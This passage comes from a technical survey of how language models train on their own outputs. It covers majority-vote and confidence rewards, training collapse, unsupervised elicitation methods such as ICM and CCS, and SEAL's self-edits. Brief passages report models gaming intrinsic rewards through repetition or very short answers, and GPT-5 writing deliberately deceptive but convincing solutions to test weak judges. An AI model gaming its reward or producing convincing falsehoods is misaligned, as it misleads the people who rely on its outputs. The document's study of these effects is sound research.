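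Trying every combination of answers is impossible when there are many questions. The researchers instead use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and has the model answer it again with its current answers to the other questions included in the prompt. They treat debate between two copies of a model as the same procedure with only two answers. A related algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), scores each answer based on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

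The argument that coherence should improve accuracy comes from statistical learning theory. The negative of $\chi$ is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's probabilities. Answers that follow a simple pattern need few bits, and a simple pattern that fits known cases is less likely to do so by accident. If $N$ randomly chosen questions have known answers, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

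$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 known answers and $\delta = 0.05$, a set of answers that takes 1,000 bits to describe is guaranteed to be within 32 percentage points, and one that takes 100 bits is guaranteed to be within 10.

The guarantee is only useful if the correct answers are coherent by the model's standards. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the probabilities used are those closest to the distribution that the true answers come from. A pretrained model is the natural source of these probabilities because it has seen the most data. But if its pretraining text was consistently wrong about a subject, the most coherent answers will be wrong too. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining rules out most beliefs that are coherent but false, though they leave open whether it rules out enough of them to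 single out the truth.

The theorem also does not directly apply to actual self-improvement, because the formula needs known answers and a self-training model has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's probabilities already reflect the correct answers in its pretraining data, so coherence alone can replace coherence plus known answers. They support this with an informal argument.

In one of their small experiments, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. The researchers also measured how much more probable the solutions to about five related problems became when the model scored them together rather than separately, and the honest solutions did better on this measure. Comparing answers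 can evidently reveal errors that a weak judge misses when it scores each answer alone, at least when a simple prompt produced the deception.

In the other, a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions and revised its answers over 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling, with no change to its weights. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and on questions outside the set it rose from about 30% to 40%. In earlier trials, the answers sometimes narrowed to a small range of poor ones, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original prompt. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but choosing that round requires knowing the right answers. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model using Meta's own prompts, so the method probably recovered an ability that a better prompt would also have revealed.

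## What happens when confidence or majority vote is the only reward

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 replace the grading prompt with an intrinsic reward, which depends only on how confident the model is or how often its samples agree. Because these methods use no rubric or judging examples, they test most directly what a model can gain from its own evaluation of its answers. Most experiments use mathematics problems because a program can easily compare the final answers.

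### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program treats the most common final answer as the correct one. The reward for a solution $y$ is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

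The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares solutions to the same question. It makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The majority vote is repeated during training, so the labels can change.

Training with majority vote as the only reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 problems from MATH. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model had started barely above guessing on GPQA, so its votes gave it little to learn from.

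Much of the gain in mathematics may have come from learning to finish an answer. Zuo and colleagues sorted the MATH problems by difficulty. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 36.3% of the middle level but only 25.9% of the easiest, where its solutions averaged 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. It was probably rambling, since it did worse on the easier problems and wrote longer solutions to them. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens.

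The trained models also beat the starting model's majority vote, by more than 20 points in one case. A model that only learned to give the starting model's most common answer every time could at best match that vote. But what a model learns on one problem can also change its majority answer on another, because it uses the same weights for both.

Zuo and colleagues give a different reason why training works even when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37% of problems at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that when the most common answer was wrong, most wrong answers still differed from it and correctly got zero reward.

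That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the rewards can be correct even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 10% of the solutions to a problem are right, 17% share one wrong answer, and the other 73% have various other wrong answers. Majority vote rewards only the 17%. The rewards are correct for the 73%, which are wrong and get nothing, but training still makes the wrong majority answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

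### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward doesn't need several samples or a final answer to compare. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the $n$ tokens of a response:

$$r_{\text{certainty}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. An entropy reward is higher when the model is less uncertain about each next token:

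$$r_{\text{entropy}}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the model is sure of the next token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Neither formula measures whether the response is true.

### An answer at 40 percent

With a majority-vote reward, the formula for the best solution under a KL penalty becomes very simple. If the most common answer has probability $p$, one round of training can raise it to at most

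$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of an answer that starts at 0.40 can rise to 0.64 in the first round, 0.83 in the second and 0.93 in the third. Real training usually moves only part of the way toward these values. As with other forms of sharpening, the increase is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. The sample may happen to misrepresent the model's preference, or the model may really prefer a wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, they prove that the chance of the first error with $m$ samples is at most

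$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that a single sample is right. If $\rho$ is 0.6, a vote among 201 samples is wrong less than 2% of the time. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the same vote is wrong more than 98% of the time.

An answer's share of the vote gives some indication of whether it is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that very common answers are mostly right, rare ones are mostly wrong, and those in between are unreliable. Wang and colleagues therefore train more cautiously when the vote is divided, and their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But when a model confidently prefers a wrong answer, the vote looks the same as it would if that answer were right.

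### Early gains, then collapse

The most thorough study of these rewards is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally compares the model's answers with known ones. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 math problems, once rewarding answers that matched the true ones and once rewarding answers that matched the majority vote.

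At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the true answer, and sometimes better, on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, because the model increasingly gave the same wrong answer each time it tried a question.

He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse, though in different ways:

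| Reward | What it favors | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | High probability per token | Repetition |

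Using probability as the score, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, penalizes longer answers. Averaging the score over tokens removes that penalty, but a model can then raise its score by adding repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. Better settings may exist, but collapse is not a fault of one badly tuned method.

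### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. On the two that improved, the highest-reward solution was usually right from early on, so the model already tended to be most confident when it was correct.

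The gains can still spread to other problems. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. Its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Becoming more decisive in general was apparently enough to correct them. Both problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly, however, so they were favorable cases.

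A larger test used 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, every majority vote in training was wrong, but accuracy still rose on two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The labels couldn't have taught the model correct answers. Training may instead have reinforced something the model could already do, either finishing its solutions and committing to its likeliest answer, or reasoning soundly until a late mistake.

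### Why small training sets are safer

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of steps at 600. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions. The model also changed less with 32 problems, where its KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057, about half the value for 512.

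The small size of the training set helps to explain why test-time training can work. After training on only the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the model became more accurate on them and on AIME 2024, and it did not collapse. The researchers suggest that a small set leads the model to memorize a few answers, while a large one changes its general behavior.

He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse to measure how suitable a base model is for ordinary reinforcement learning. They count the training steps until fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true ones. Across seven models, a later collapse went with a larger gain from training on true answers, and it predicted that gain better than pass@k did. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. Finding the point of collapse requires correct answers, because it is defined by comparing the rewards with true ones,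 so their claim that the test needs no correct answers holds only for the training.

### How problems pull each other toward one answer

In an extreme collapse, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would not cause this, because different problems would still have different answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the weights that problems share.

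In Ding's simplest model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, say yes and no. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of yes on problem $i$. Training changes it at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence, and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. With votes among three samples, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of yes. It is the average push toward whichever answer is already more likely.

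If the model leans toward yes on half the problems and equally strongly toward no on the other half, the pushes cancel and the second term is zero. But suppose the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 62% on every problem, and chance then shifts all of them slightly toward yes. The probability of yes rises to 65% on the first half, and the probability of no falls to 59% on the second. The push toward yes is now 0.068 and the push toward no only 0.044, so the shift grows. This happens as long as the model's probabilities are between about 21% and 79%.

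Each problem gets only one $N$-th of the training, so a larger set takes longer to settle and gives the shared shift more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, $a$ is the starting confidence in log-odds, and $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Well above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer.

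A different kind of coupling protects the model from collapse. When the model becomes surer of its answer to one problem, it also becomes surer of its existing answers to the others, so it settles on all of them faster. If this effect is strong enough, adding more problems doesn't cause collapse, however many there are. This coupling keeps the answers different from one another but doesn't correct the wrong ones.

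Ding tested the idea on a small neural network that compared the sums of two groups of digits. A version built so that no shared push was possible never collapsed, and adding a shared push made it collapse. But measurements of the starting network were no better at predicting collapse than a rule that always predicted it, partly because the couplings changed during training. Ding did not test pretrained language models. The critical number of 536 depends on the chosen value of $\lambda$, so its closeness to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse is a coincidence.

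### The other "model collapse"

The term "model collapse" more often refers to a different problem, described by Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, that occurs when developers pretrain each new model on text from the previous one instead of human text. Each model learns from a finite sample, so rare material gradually disappears. A phrase that appears in one in a thousand items has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand, and once it is missing, later models can't learn it from that text.

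Model collapse needs no reward and happens over several generations of models. The collapse under majority voting happens within a single training run, because the reward favors agreement whether or not the answers are right. Adding human text to the pretraining data can help with model collapse, but it wouldn't stop majority voting from rewarding a wrong answer that most of the samples share.

### Random and wrong rewards

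An early gain doesn't show that the vote itself taught the model anything. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some deliberately useless, and tested it on the same 500 MATH problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
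| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Part of that ability was reasoning by writing Python code, which it couldn't run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Random rewards eventually raised that share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

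The useless rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and some made them worse. Majority-vote training on the test questions also failed to help many of the non-Qwen models, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for several. In a revised abstract from 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that such gains on Qwen models need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

It is less clear why random rewards change anything, since their effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.80 can gain 0.16 but one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002, which may favor behaviors that are already common. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably reproduce the gain.

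Other researchers suspect that the model had memorized the test. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated calculations and improved steadily only when the rewards were correct.

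But memorization can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain these gains. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because those models write fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards produced no consistent gain.

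Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that suggestion with two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, after its developers had begun adding more specialized data. Both versions trained on the same solutions with the same random rewards, then answered newly generated arithmetic problems. When the later version had written the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. The difference must lie in the models, since everything else was the same.

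Results varied widely between runs. With solutions from the earlier version, the later one went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, but choosing one run out of 16 adds far too little information to teach a model arithmetic.

Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A slightly later version's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but never exceeded 23% without that instruction. This is strong evidence of elicitation, because neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn.

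### What this implies for written grades

He et al. exclude general self-rewarding with a judge from their study, so their results don't show that it must collapse in the same way. Their closest test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions and then, when prompted again, judged whether each was correct.

Rewarding solutions by the model's own verdicts worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. The accuracy of the verdicts dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while the solutions kept improving. An instruction-tuned model went from just above 60% to over 80%, but its base model improved with only one of the two judging prompts that He and colleagues tried. They class the verdicts as an external reward because checking the arithmetic is easier than finding a solution, but the verdicts still came from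 the model.

A written judgment can therefore contain information that a vote lacks, at least when checking is easy. Answers to everyday requests can't be checked so simply, and a judge's grades can rise without the answers getting better, as they did in Meta-Rewarding. Yuan and colleagues ran only a few rounds and used an outside model to help decide when to stop each one, so their experiment can't show how long training on written grades alone would keep working.

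## Labels drawn from a model without human supervision

If self-training mainly draws out knowledge a model already has, it might be most useful where people can't check the answers. For example, a model may one day be able to tell whether a research plan is sound when its trainers cannot. Training it on their judgments could then teach it to repeat their mistakes or to write whatever they find convincing. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to avoid this by having the model label claims as true or false and then training it on those labels.

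*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced an early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It searches a model's internal activations for a pattern that, like truth, never holds for both a statement and its negation.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presented Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which works from a base model's output probabilities instead. It searches for a set of labels that predict one another and don't contradict. The score of a labeled set $D$ is

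$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. To compute the sum, a program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labeled claims as few-shot examples, and records the log-probability of the hidden label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions under simple rules, for instance that two different answers to one arithmetic problem can't both be right. The constant $\alpha$ is usually 50.

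Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in each row have the same probability. Each contradictory pair counts twice because the formula for $I(D)$ includes both orders of every pair.

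| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | First term | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.96 | −8.2 | 4 | −12.2 |

Four identical labels are the easiest to predict, since the model can copy the pattern, and they would score highest without the penalty. The second row reverses every label in the first and is equally consistent. It scores lower only because the model assigns a lower probability to someone calling both lying and hacking harmless. Logical consistency therefore narrows the options, but the final choice depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

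With thousands of claims, nobody can try every set of labels, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
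5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, then return to step 2.

The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by two points has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some changes that lower the score early on helps the search move away from a poor start.

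Suppose the search begins by randomly labeling claim 1 True, which is wrong, and later labels claim 4 True. When it reaches claim 2, the model predicts True, which contradicts the label on claim 1. The repair step compares the two consistent options and changes claim 1 to False because that fits better with claim 4. Claim 3 then becomes False as well.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the finished labels. As in Self-Instruct, the model's prompt includes examples when it generates the data but not when it trains on that data.

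### Close to the accuracy of true labels

The table shows accuracy on four tasks. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is right. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In the Alpaca task, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and in the last task it picks which of two blog posts a man wrote. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks.

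| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

On Alpaca, each training label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority judgment of four, so the human labels that ICM beat there were noisy. The gender task comes closest to the intended use. Five hired annotators were right only 60% of the time on it, about 20 percentage points below the model trained on its own labels.

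Wen and colleagues also took correct labels and changed some at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. These labels worked much worse than ICM's, probably because ICM's mistakes follow a pattern the model already uses. This helps when the pattern is close to the truth, but it would also make a consistent misconception easy to learn.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule behind the TruthfulQA result used the true labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if they were both true or both false. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all had to share a label. Since London and Rome are obviously wrong, the rule reveals that Moscow and Saint Petersburg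 are wrong too. This leak probably explains only part of the score, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant without human preference labels. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, ICM labeled 6,000 response comparisons from a set of nearly 400,000, and a reward model trained on those 6,000 labeled the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the unsupervised reward model, won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart.

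The current version uses the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and its results are more mixed. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the unsupervised one ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. With 5,000 comparisons each, the reward model trained on human labels now did better on average than the unsupervised one. In both versions, another of Anthropic's production reward models scored the assistants, so the comparison measures agreement with Anthropic's usual standard. People still wrote the instruction to look for the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" response, and without it nothing would lead the model to favor one kind of coherence over another.

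### A preference the model had no reason to hold

Wen and colleagues designed a task on which ICM should fail by imagining someone who loves poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, counted that one as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

A rule about a single word should be easy to learn from labeled examples, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The trouble is that nothing in the prompt or the model's idea of a good poem points to the sun. No label-free method could discover this preference, and a success would have meant that the answers had leaked. The failure fits the elicitation reading because ICM worked on concepts the model had already met in pretraining, such as correct arithmetic, and not on one that existed only in the researchers' heads. (It can't rule out that ICM sometimes improves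 a skill, which doesn't require outside information.)

Shrivastava and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which shows the model what the task looks like but not which answers are right. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct examples. A simple method that uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next, making them consistent between rounds, closed 83–100%. Methods that need much less computation therefore seem able to recover most of what ICM does.

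The prompt format may also account for some of the original gap. The prompts ended in a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number, and removing it raised zero-shot accuracy slightly. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. With the higher baseline, much less of the improvement can be attributed to ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why the two figures differ, though differences in the prompt format may be part of the reason.

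The same team had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Someone without the right answers couldn't measure this accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop the search.

Training on a model's own labels also stopped matching training on true labels when the training set was larger. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, training on true labels gained roughly ten more points. Their unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to near chance. They didn't test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small training set mostly draws out what the model already knows, while the model also learns new things from a large one. This would limit how much a model can gain from its own labels.

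### Three harder tests

The benchmarks above are unusually easy because true and false claims are about equally common, every claim has an answer, and nothing in the text stands out more than whether it is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes these advantages one at a time. It tests CCS, several related classifiers, and the repeated few-shot method, which stands in for ICM because it needs less compute. The study did not run ICM itself or fine-tune any model.

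The first test added a distraction to GSM8K. The model had to pick the better of two solutions, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. Most fell by less than five points when the distraction was extra punctuation, and by less than two when it was a change of tense, so the drop depends on how prominent the distraction is.

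A more natural version used statements by politicians and other public figures. Although the prompt clearly asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, because political leaning was the stronger pattern in the data.

The second test changed the balance of examples, because someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75. A classifier trained on labeled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task,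 scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

Imbalanced training data doesn't always hurt CCS. On GSM8K, it got worse when every training solution was correct but did as well as usual or better when every one was wrong, which Canavan and colleagues hadn't expected.

The third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be sure about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions. The researchers measured this as

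$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of truth scores for mathematics and $X$ is an equal mixture of the scores for both kinds of claim. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 9, the political ones a variance of 1, and the averages are equal, the result is 90%. If a method treats the two kinds alike, it is 50%. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. A summary by the same team, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that the repeated few-shot method ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers correct.

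Two remedies helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. One combines many classifiers, in the hope that some of them distinguish true from false, and the other adds labeled examples from an easy task. A combination of classifiers passed the political test but failed a similar one with online comments, where its labels reflected toxicity even though the prompt asked about sexual content. In real use there would be no correct labels to check against, so a method could fail without anyone noticing.

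### Coherent labels that aren't true

These failures all occur because a model has to represent what different people believe in order to predict the text they write, and those beliefs can be as coherent as the truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a version of this for CCS. For each yes-or-no question, CCS trains a classifier $p$ on the model's activations for the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and the answer "no" ($x^-$), with the loss

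$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. Both terms are therefore zero if $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, where $h$ is any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions a banana. This means a loss of zero is not evidence that the classifier distinguishes true from false.

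The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, but Farquhar and colleagues also found them in experiments. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the classifiers sorted the prompts by the added word instead. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the classifiers learned her opinion. The researchers admit that the classifiers may only have checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, so this doesn't prove that the classifiers had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

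Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses the problem. It adds a requirement that CCS lacks, but a person's opinions also predict one another. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They had ICM label survey answers as the views of a particular country or political group, then used the labels as examples to predict the group's other answers. Prediction accuracy was 71.7% for countries and 81.9% for American political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% with labels from the real surveys. Using equally accurate but less coherent labels lowered prediction accuracy by about eight points.

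This result is a success for ICM and also the clearest demonstration of its limit. The same algorithm can find one coherent set of answers for Democrats and another for Republicans, depending on the description in the prompt, and where the two sets disagree about a fact, they can't both be right. Asking for the truth may usually work, but it may also bring out what people generally believe or would like to hear. The good TruthfulQA score can't settle this, because the pretraining text contains plenty of corrections to common misconceptions, and the harder case is an error that nearly everyone shares.

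### Adding a little supervision

Collin Burns, one of the developers of CCS, replies that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so one could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Choosing one of eight candidates takes just three bits of information, far less than labeling a dataset. Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss this reply, doubt that the list would be short, since the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people are all useful for predicting text on the internet, though nobody has yet counted the features. Even with a short list, people would need to know the answer to some question on which the candidates differ.

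For Qiu and colleagues, coherence works as regularization if the pretrained model is already close to the source of the true answers. That is a reasonable assumption for school mathematics but much less certain for questions beyond human knowledge. Wen and colleagues suggest that people still write the principles, ICM judges which responses follow them, and people then check whether the model has understood the principles as intended.

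A few well-chosen human labels may improve accuracy a lot. Mahbub and colleagues' method had done poorly at predicting Nigerian opinions. They then supplied the survey's answer to one question in each of four test runs, choosing the question on which ICM was least certain, and accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. Labels for randomly chosen questions gave only 42%. Such a large gain from so few labels needs a bigger test, but one correct answer could plausibly move a search from one coherent set of labels to another.

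In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model with labels from a much weaker one. One of the agents' methods uses CCS to find a possible representation of truth, then gives more weight to examples on which CCS and the weak labels agree. On comparisons of chat responses, it recovered 93% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, while the best method the researchers had tuned by hand recovered 23%. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which probably inflates the 93% figure. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Anthropic's production data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

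## When self-made data teach a model something new

The results so far mostly fit the view that training on its own output brings out abilities a model already has, but in most of those experiments the model had little else to learn from. A model that writes its own training data can also use outside sources, such as a document it was not trained on or a program that tests its answers. It can also search for a long time, find an answer it would almost never have sampled, and then train on it.

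### Learning from new documents

Learning from a document is the simplest case, because sampling can't reveal a fact the model has never seen. But training directly on a document works surprisingly badly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on single passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then asked it the questions without showing it the passage. The model got 33.5% right, compared with 32.7% before training.

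In their method, SEAL, the model first lists things that follow from the passage, a text the researchers call a self-edit. A small LoRA adapter is trained on the passage and the self-edit, and the adapted model answers the questions from memory. An outer loop then improves the self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, a program trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, and the model learns to imitate the one whose copy answered best. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a model.

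The table shows accuracy after two rounds of the outer loop, both for single passages and for 200 passages learned together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits by the starting model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

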